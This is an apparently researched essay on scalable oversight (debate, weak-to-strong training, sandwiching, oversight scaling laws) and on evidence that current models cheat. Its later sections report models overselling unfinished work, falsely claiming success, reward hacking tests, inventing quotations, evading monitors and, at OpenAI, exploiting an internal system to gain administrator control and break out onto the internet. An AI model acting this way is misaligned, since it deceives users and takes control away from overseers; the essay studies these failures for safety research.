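Without a way to establish the correct answers, a developer can't tell whether a student that disagrees with its supervisor knows better or has gone wrong. For example, suppose a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the student disagrees with it on 25. If 20 of those disagreements fall on the supervisor's mistakes and 5 on its correct answers, the student gets 75 right (60 + 20 − 5). If the numbers are reversed, it gets 45. With a ceiling of 90% in both cases, the PGR is 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second, but the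 supervisor sees 25 disagreements either way. Someone who could establish the correct answer for even a dozen of them could probably tell the cases apart.

The experiment refutes the idea that a system trained on flawed judgements can be no better than those judgements. Step 3 of the argument, in which training widens the difference between approval and truth, is therefore a tendency that depends on the errors, the model and the length of training. Burns and colleagues also kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of their development work, and the confidence loss still worked on them. This is better evidence than if they had tuned the method until the scores looked good. A developer could hope that a method that works across many model sizes will work for one more.

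That hope depends on whether the tasks with known answers resemble the others in the ways that matter. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure how well a skill carries over to a task if nobody can judge performance on it. They see two ways forward. Researchers could either understand generalization well enough to predict it, which theory so far does only for simplified models, or make the hard task easier to judge. To test either approach, they suggest using tasks that experts can judge and laypeople can't. The experts would supply the ground truth, and the laypeople would stand in for judges who can't evaluate the task.

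That arrangement would also partly solve the imitation problem, since the student would learn from real human mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues similarly suggested having third-graders supervise the strongest models of the day. Neither version would include a student with a reason to mislead its supervisor. The pretrained models in the 2023 experiment had shown no sign of having their own aims, so a high PGR is evidence that weak labels can bring out what a model knows, but hardly any evidence about a model that would rather hide it.

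## Debate: helping a weaker judge decide between stronger models

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labelled every example without help, and the researchers tried to keep the student from learning the mistakes in the labels. Scalable oversight helps the judge make fewer mistakes to begin with, usually by using other AI systems, which the judge may have no reason to trust. Debate, the best-studied of these methods, is meant to work without that trust. Two models defend opposing answers, each gains by exposing the other's errors, and the judge has to settle only the point on which they disagree.

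If debate works, it weakens step 2 of the argument, because a judge's approval could stay close to the truth on questions the judge doesn't understand as a whole.

### A debate about a holiday

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model gave the most true, useful information. Only one model can win, and training rewards each for winning.

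"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The Alaska model then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge changes sides. The Bali model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska model has no answer, Bali wins.

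The judge didn't know about the passport problem or its solution, but each model had a reason to mention whatever weakened the other's case. The debate also skipped most of what matters about a holiday, such as the beaches and the summer temperatures. Each statement answers the one before it, so a debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't judge a champion's move, but can count the score after two equally strong players have finished the game from that position, and the result is evidence about the move.

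Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a model does best by giving an answer that will survive attack, and after training, developers can use its answers without holding a debate each time. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish whether the claim holds in a given setting.

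The debaters also need evidence that neither can fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the imaginary vault, two models could argue about the camera image indefinitely. Debate would help only if one model could direct the judge to something the judge can check, such as a screen in front of the lens.

### What the 2018 theorem proves

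Irving and colleagues studied how hard a question debate could settle in principle by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer the questions in a class called P. If a model supplies a solution and the program only checks it, the program can also answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Each further round of replies can extend the range again. With optimal play and polynomially many rounds, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

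Counting prime numbers shows how this works. A judge can test whether one number is prime but can't check every number up to a huge limit. Suppose a model claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. It must also say how many of them are below 500. It correctly answers 95, which implies that there are 74 in the upper half, where there are 73. Its opponent points to the upper half, and the model has to split that range too. After about ten halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of 10¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 332 halvings would be enough.

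The theorem assumes that both models play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. Human judges get tired and can be persuaded by bad arguments. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

A later theorem, from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), concerns how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other either accepts the results or points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads that step's location, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation of s simple logical steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The theorem again assumes that the debaters are all-powerful.

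Reducing how much a judge has to check would be useful even without superintelligence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* warns that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is beyond expert understanding. A reviewer who has to approve 10,000 lines of new code would have a much easier job if a critic could point to the one line in dispute.

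### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent always knows which half contains the false count because it has unlimited computing power. A real model might know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Barnes reported in 2020 that it had arisen by itself in debate experiments.

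*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, and it loses if it challenges the wrong one. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater has to guess again. Guessing at random, it would pick the right range six times in a row about once in a million debates.

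A judge could run the fast test too, so this lie would fail in practice. The example represents questions where the debaters have good reasons to believe an answer but can't convey those reasons to the judge. Experts are often in that position when a long argument reaches a conclusion they know is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that changes what the honest debater has to do. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. In the example, the estimator would say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This is enough to defeat the argument, because it needs all ten claims to be true.

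To earn a reward, the prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The reward is proportional to the error. But the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick one of the nine true claims. The 90% estimate for that claim was only 10 points too low, so the prover gains little. If it hides the flaw again at the next level, the error there is at most 1 point.

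Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep any dishonest prover's average reward across the questions small, using a bounded amount of computation beyond the prover's. That bound grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims the factor is about a billion, so arguments have to branch very little.

An honest prover is sure to win only if it can correctly answer every subquestion its argument raises and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be mistaken to remove the majority, so the argument has a ρ of 4. An argument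 that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10, because if each claim is wrong 1% of the time, the conclusion can be wrong up to 10% of the time.

Stability also affects how well the protocol could train a model. The honest prover's guaranteed reward for an argument of depth d is 1/ρ^(d+1). At a depth of three, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the one that needs every claim. As the reward shrinks, the estimator needs more computation to keep dishonest provers' rewards below it. The protocol rejects true conclusions that have no stable argument, which is safe but makes the system less useful.

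Even the theory has needed correction. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined the paper as co-authors for the corrected version, dated July 2026.

### Sandwiching

Proofs about ideal debaters can't show whether real judges reach the right verdict. Researchers can test that with the arrangement Bowkis and colleagues suggest, in which non-experts judge and experts supply the ground truth. For instance, people without medical training might use an oversight method to supervise a model that answers medical questions, with doctors checking the results. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Ajeya Cotra described it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022.

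This lets researchers study the capability gap before superintelligence exists. Kim and colleagues describe two limits of the design. The non-experts have to understand the task well enough to evaluate arguments about it, which may not be possible when the task is superhuman. At that point, there would also be no experts who could check the result.

Many experiments on debate create the gap between the judge and the debaters by hiding information from the judge. In the first of these, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

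In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate using written passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests in 2024 to mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains or none.

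Part of debate's early success came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. That would help people supervise an agent whose actions nobody can follow in full. It would help less when the judge has all the evidence but can't understand it, which is the harder case with a superintelligence.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied what makes debate work when nothing is hidden from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The scores below give equal weight to accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on incorrect ones.

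| Task | Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
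| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had the criticism, which it treated as testimony to summarise. The gap in how many problems the two models could solve doesn't explain the pattern, since the programming pair with the widest gap gained nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

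Where debate worked, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions, the error that training would otherwise reinforce. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. This is convenient for developers, but it leaves open whether long debates can achieve the results the theorems predict.

Kim and colleagues varied the strength of each participant, using GPT-4o as the stronger model and GPT-4 Turbo as the weaker one. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one.

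| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Judge | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 62.19% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 60.31% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 67.47% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 69.06% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 57.35% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | 74.37% |

Kim and colleagues found that a stronger dishonest debater lowered accuracy from 62.19% to 60.31%. Upgrading the honest debater instead raised accuracy by 5.3 points, to 67.47%, and upgrading the judge as well added another 6.9 points. They concluded that a stronger judge is more important than a stronger honest debater.

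The other results count against that conclusion. When the dishonest debater was stronger, upgrading the judge lowered accuracy from 60.31% to 57.35%. When GPT-4o was both judge and dishonest debater, upgrading the honest debater raised accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. Accuracy in these debates depended most on the honest debater being at least as strong as its opponent. Developers can arrange that by having a model debate a copy of itself, although the copy is an equal opponent only if lying is no easier than telling the truth.

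### Human and AI judges

These judges were all AI systems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested people, with 507 participants across five conditions. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

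Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser that argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. So debate helped judges when a single adviser did not, but they were still wrong on more than 40% of the questions. Developers could get higher accuracy by using only the more confident verdicts. Among judges who said they were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, though they made up only about a quarter of the total. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

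The results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. Both had less room to improve than the human participants because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. In that condition, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

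People could never judge all the debates that training would need, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, much as a reward model does in RLHF. If AI judges respond to debate differently from people, good results with human judges may not hold for AI judges.

### Training with a critic

Most of these experiments used debate only to judge finished answers. Debate was originally meant for training, where a model has many chances to discover what fools the judge. Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

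Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote a solution as the solver, then a critique of it as the critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes accepted the answer, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

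Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while true accuracy fell, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The model learned to insert remarks disguised as comments from the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Debate reached 74.7%, recovering about 45% of that gap, and accuracy stayed near this peak as training continued. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

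In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think that, without a restriction like this, debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge by default.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the solver reply now helped, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. This result, obtained under the pressure of training, qualifies the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals add nothing.

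In a separate test, the researchers trained critics with the correct answers. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the truth. This is a problem for Irving's central claim, because a debater can know that a solution is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge.

All these results come from mathematics, where a judge who doubts an argument can sometimes work out the answer independently. Kenton and colleagues warn that false but plausible arguments may be much harder to recognise in domains without such a check. Their solver and judge also came from the same family of models, so they may have had more in common than a person and a superintelligence would.

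### How success falls as the gap grows

Researchers can't test a superhuman gap, but they can measure how oversight changes across smaller ones and extend the curve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If an overseer has a rating of E_G and its opponent a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

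p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

On the Elo scale, an opponent rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time. Engels and colleagues took Chatbot Arena ratings as their measure of general ability and fitted separate ratings for four oversight games. They used these ratings to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the supervised system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

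| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help the other villagers find a hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate does less than 2 percentage points better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Its large lead over the other games is misleading because random play almost never wins those. As the gap widens further, success in the other games generally falls, and debate's success rate tends towards 50%.

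The trends are more encouraging for debate than these numbers. On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning the judge over. In the backdoor game, the attackers gained more from extra capability than the inspectors did, because they more often produced a working backdoor, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether it helps to cross a gap in several steps, with each supervised model then overseeing the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The table below applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming for simplicity that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability.

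| Overseer's advantage against an equally capable opponent | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |

Intermediate steps help when, between equally capable systems, overseeing is easier than evading oversight, though too many steps still add too many chances to fail. Without that advantage, dividing the capability gap into steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. The second form of the objection therefore holds only if the gaps between intermediate systems are small and the overseer has the easier task at each step.

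Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent in their calculation, and the opponents in their games were ordinary models told to play an adversary. They also assume that the two debaters really oppose each other. Advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, which would remove the judge's only protection.

### Whether anyone uses it

*Comprehension Audits* states in passing, without basing the claim on a survey, that there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. Companies keep much of their training secret, so undocumented use is possible. The Google DeepMind experiment shows that at least one company is testing debate on capable models. It also suggests why adoption might be slow, since debate training took more steps than training without a critic to reach its best accuracy and was harder to keep stable.

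Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that baseline methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but that researchers have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He expects much of what works now to start breaking down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman".

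## Cheating by current models: the evidence that present techniques are immature

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Greenblatt reports that two Anthropic models he worked with, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold unfinished work, played down problems and cheated on hard tasks. If developers can't prevent this in products they already sell, then present techniques are immature, as the first form of the objection assumes. People draw very different conclusions from that premise, and it supports some better than others.

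### Work that only looks finished

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can carry on with one operation while another is waiting. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code, and in its summary the model called the result an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really converted the program, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again did only part of the job without saying so.

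Another time, a model ran a script to set up new computers, received error messages showing that the script had failed, but reported success. In a third case, a model wrote questions that should have required several steps of reasoning, but gave away an intermediate result in the question itself. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without mentioning this, then named the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

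As in the vault example, the model had information that its report left out, though here a simple question was enough to reveal it. Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models tell direct and obviously intentional lies, but he has seen something close. One of his safeguards let a model stop work only by printing a statement that it had gone through an entire checklist, and the model sometimes printed the statement without having done so.

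The behaviour was worst on very large or difficult tasks, tasks unlike ordinary programming, and tasks whose results were hard to check with a program. On some such tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers, which were much more likely to notice cheating if he told them which kind to look for. But they sometimes judged bad work to be good because the write-up was confident, so a run in which the model cheated could look better than an honest one while achieving less.

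Greenblatt's best guess is that training rewards apparent success on tasks that are hard to grade, which would make the behaviour an example of step 3 in commercial products. He doesn't think the models are following a hidden plan. His evidence comes mostly from his own experience with models, which he pushes harder than most users do, and he can't always tell misalignment from lack of ability. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much rarer within a year and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

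### How often models cheat

Researchers can measure cheating by giving a model a programming task with no honest solution, so that it must either admit failure or cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from spring 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces Anthropic's results for five models, with and without an instruction not to cheat.

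| Model | Cheated by default | Cheated when told not to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The default rate hardly differed between models, but the instruction worked much better on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, as they would be if each model made 40 attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

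The evaluation group Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 its own impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of concealment. The 29% and Anthropic's 45% measure different things, since a model can cheat and admit it, or claim success without doing anything. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5's deception rate on an impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% under a stricter definition of deception.

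Models also cheat on tasks that can be done without cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden "flag" within set limits, and any shortcut outside them counts as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. When the testers asked afterwards, most models would not admit to doing anything wrong. That is a worse sign than Greenblatt's experience, in which models usually admitted cheating when he asked.

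In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests agents for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Such large differences suggest developers can already remove much of this kind of cheating.

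However, TechRadar reports that Gray Swan argues developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to 0%, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be 98%.

Figures from ordinary use are lower. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined records of real coding sessions for overselling and for attempts to weaken monitoring or review, and judged nearly 2% of the records severe. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had caught attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A coding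 session contains many completions, and the two studies looked for different behaviour, so the gap between the two figures is smaller than it seems.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and a third that found the opposite. The evidence is stronger that a given model cheats more on harder tasks. A new model may therefore cheat less than its predecessor on a fixed set of tasks but just as much on the harder work that people now give it. Greenblatt suspects this makes developers' published results look better than his own experience.

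### Training against cheating

Penalizing models for cheating during training, the obvious remedy, sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, according to Rob Wiblin's summary of three public lectures Christiano gave in November 2026 on the risk of AI systems taking control from people. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial".

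Blocking particular ways to cheat has also had limited success. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands for the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried others to get around the block. A more serious case came to light at OpenAI in July 2026. For over two months, models in training had exploited an internal software system, first to message each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed. It revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

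Plain instructions now seem to reduce cheating much more than they did in 2025. In a test that year by the evaluation organisation METR, a model that cheated in 80% of runs still did so in 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and in 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack. With a plain instruction, Opus 4.7's rate fell from 45% to 12.5%, although the tests differed.

Another technique, inoculation prompting, deals with a side effect of cheating. Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. With inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the loophole. Exploiting it is then no longer disobedient, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero calls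 this more successful than other remedies, but researchers don't fully understand why it works, and it has known gaps.

In the discussion of *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, one contributor points out that a model that never cheats in training might never cheat under any conditions, or might cheat only when it would gain by cheating. Both kinds of model would get the same score in training, just as the direct translator and the human simulator do, but they would behave differently once the second kind found an opportunity that its developers had not foreseen.

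### Why current failures may be the easy kind

Several researchers who know these results still think well of current models. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's alignment methods, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to fail to report flawed code, though it also tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. Two months later, Anthropic described Opus 5 as its most aligned model yet, based on an automated audit.

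Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough, partly because models learn to understand human values from their training text. David Dalrymple, who had proposed proving claims about the effects of an AI's actions, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. Leike thinks developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve.

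These views are compatible with much of what Greenblatt describes. A model can understand what people want, respect it in most conversations and still oversell its work on a long project that nobody can easily check. Greenblatt attributes his disagreement with Anthropic's reports partly to his unusual use of the models and partly to the company relying too much on its own measures and on how its staff use the models.

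Hubinger is very worried about future models because he thinks the failures so far have been the easy version of the problem. When people can read a record of what a model did and see what went wrong, they have ground truth for correcting its training. The misaligned behaviour that researchers had found by then was also easy to recognise. Bad intentions appeared in the models' written reasoning, were barely concealed, and reappeared in artificial scenarios. If alignment required only removing such faults, Hubinger would expect developers to succeed. He compares the difficulty in that case to inventing the steam engine, but fears that the real difficulty may be closer to that of the Apollo programme. Leike makes the same point in his remark about alignment "on easy mode".

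Hubinger gives two reasons to expect failures that are harder to deal with. First, more capable models will be better at hiding misbehaviour, and models are already getting better at recognising tests. Second, developers will increasingly train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit. Gaining money and influence and avoiding shutdown help a model succeed at such tasks, so training would reward them. Such training could produce a model with lasting goals of its own, which would then have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes those goals. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this kind of training would be catastrophic at 20–25%. In late 2025 he still considered it the most concerning possibility, and thought it had barely been tested because little training of that kind had taken place.

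The claim that people can recognise today's failures needs care, because unrecognised failures are never recorded. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue of agents that acted against their users' intentions, lists 44 cases, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. It can't show how many others went unnoticed. The models at OpenAI misused an internal system for two months before a crash exposed it. Hubinger judged in late 2025 that people could still understand what models did by reviewing it directly, but developers have since released more capable models.

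OpenAI tested how its monitor for coding agents handles an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI took cases that deserved a 3 and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave at least a 2 to 95% of them, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half, so most would not have reached a person.

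Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes the view that reports of open cheating are a good sign about OpenAI's ability to catch more dangerous behaviour. But the article also notes that statements about being tested were far less common in GPT-5.6 Sol's output than in GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

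### Aligning products and aligning superintelligence

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, an essay from March 2026, generalizes this difference. It defines product alignment as making AI that does approximately what people ask in practice, and superintelligence alignment as knowing how to build minds so that things go well even if those minds become far more capable than people. The essay argues that success at the first does not imply success at the second, and that talk of progress on "alignment" hides this.

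Companies have good reasons to work on product alignment, since it makes AI more useful at once, suits their staff's skills, and allows experiments that give quick results. With a superintelligence, some experiments would be safe only if the theory behind them were already right. The system might also know it was being experimented on and produce misleading data. Under the strict test the essay proposes, an obedient system was never aligned in the full sense if people can use it to build a research system that discovers new methods and breaks its makers' safeguards.

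One critic replied that no sensible model could pass this test. A researcher defending against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, may need a model to write one, and a well-meaning model would help. The essay's author answered that the standard may look unreasonable today, but that a world with superintelligence can't last if anyone can get such a system to destroy it. Another critic suggested that governments could provide the protection instead of the model, by watching for dangerous AI development as they do for nuclear weapons.

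The same critic who raised the jailbreak case asked for evidence that present methods would fail on more capable models. A model that follows a written constitution might help to build successors that hold to it more deeply. The author conceded that the essay had not explained why each method would fail. Another commenter thought the companies should instead have to show that a system is safe before they go ahead. One reader objected that Anthropic already goes beyond making an obedient product by training Claude to refuse or redirect some requests.

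These replies weaken the claim that the two problems need entirely different methods, but they don't show that good behaviour in a product is evidence about a superintelligence. A commenter made this remaining point more precise by distinguishing local alignment, which holds within known conditions, from asymptotic alignment, where confidence in a system's alignment grows as it does more work. The author accepted these terms as an improvement. Gray Swan's 0.8% measures local alignment. It would count towards asymptotic alignment only if there were reason to think the rate would stay low or fall as models took on work that nobody can check.

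### What follows from immature techniques

Present techniques are immature, as the objection says. Where testers know what cheating looks like, the gap between 62.8% and 0.8% suggests that the remaining problem is largely one of practice. But nobody has shown that better practice would be enough for work that experts struggle to judge.

The mildest conclusion, that researchers should fix present faults first, is only partly right. These faults already waste users' time, and a company that can't trust its models' reports can't safely rely on those models for research. But not everyone should put off the harder problem to work on them. Companies have commercial reasons to fix the faults that customers notice, so Greenblatt thinks people who care mainly about safety should concentrate on work that is very hard to check. He also warns that choosing training methods by how well the resulting models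 behave in use may favour models that still cheat in training but look good elsewhere.

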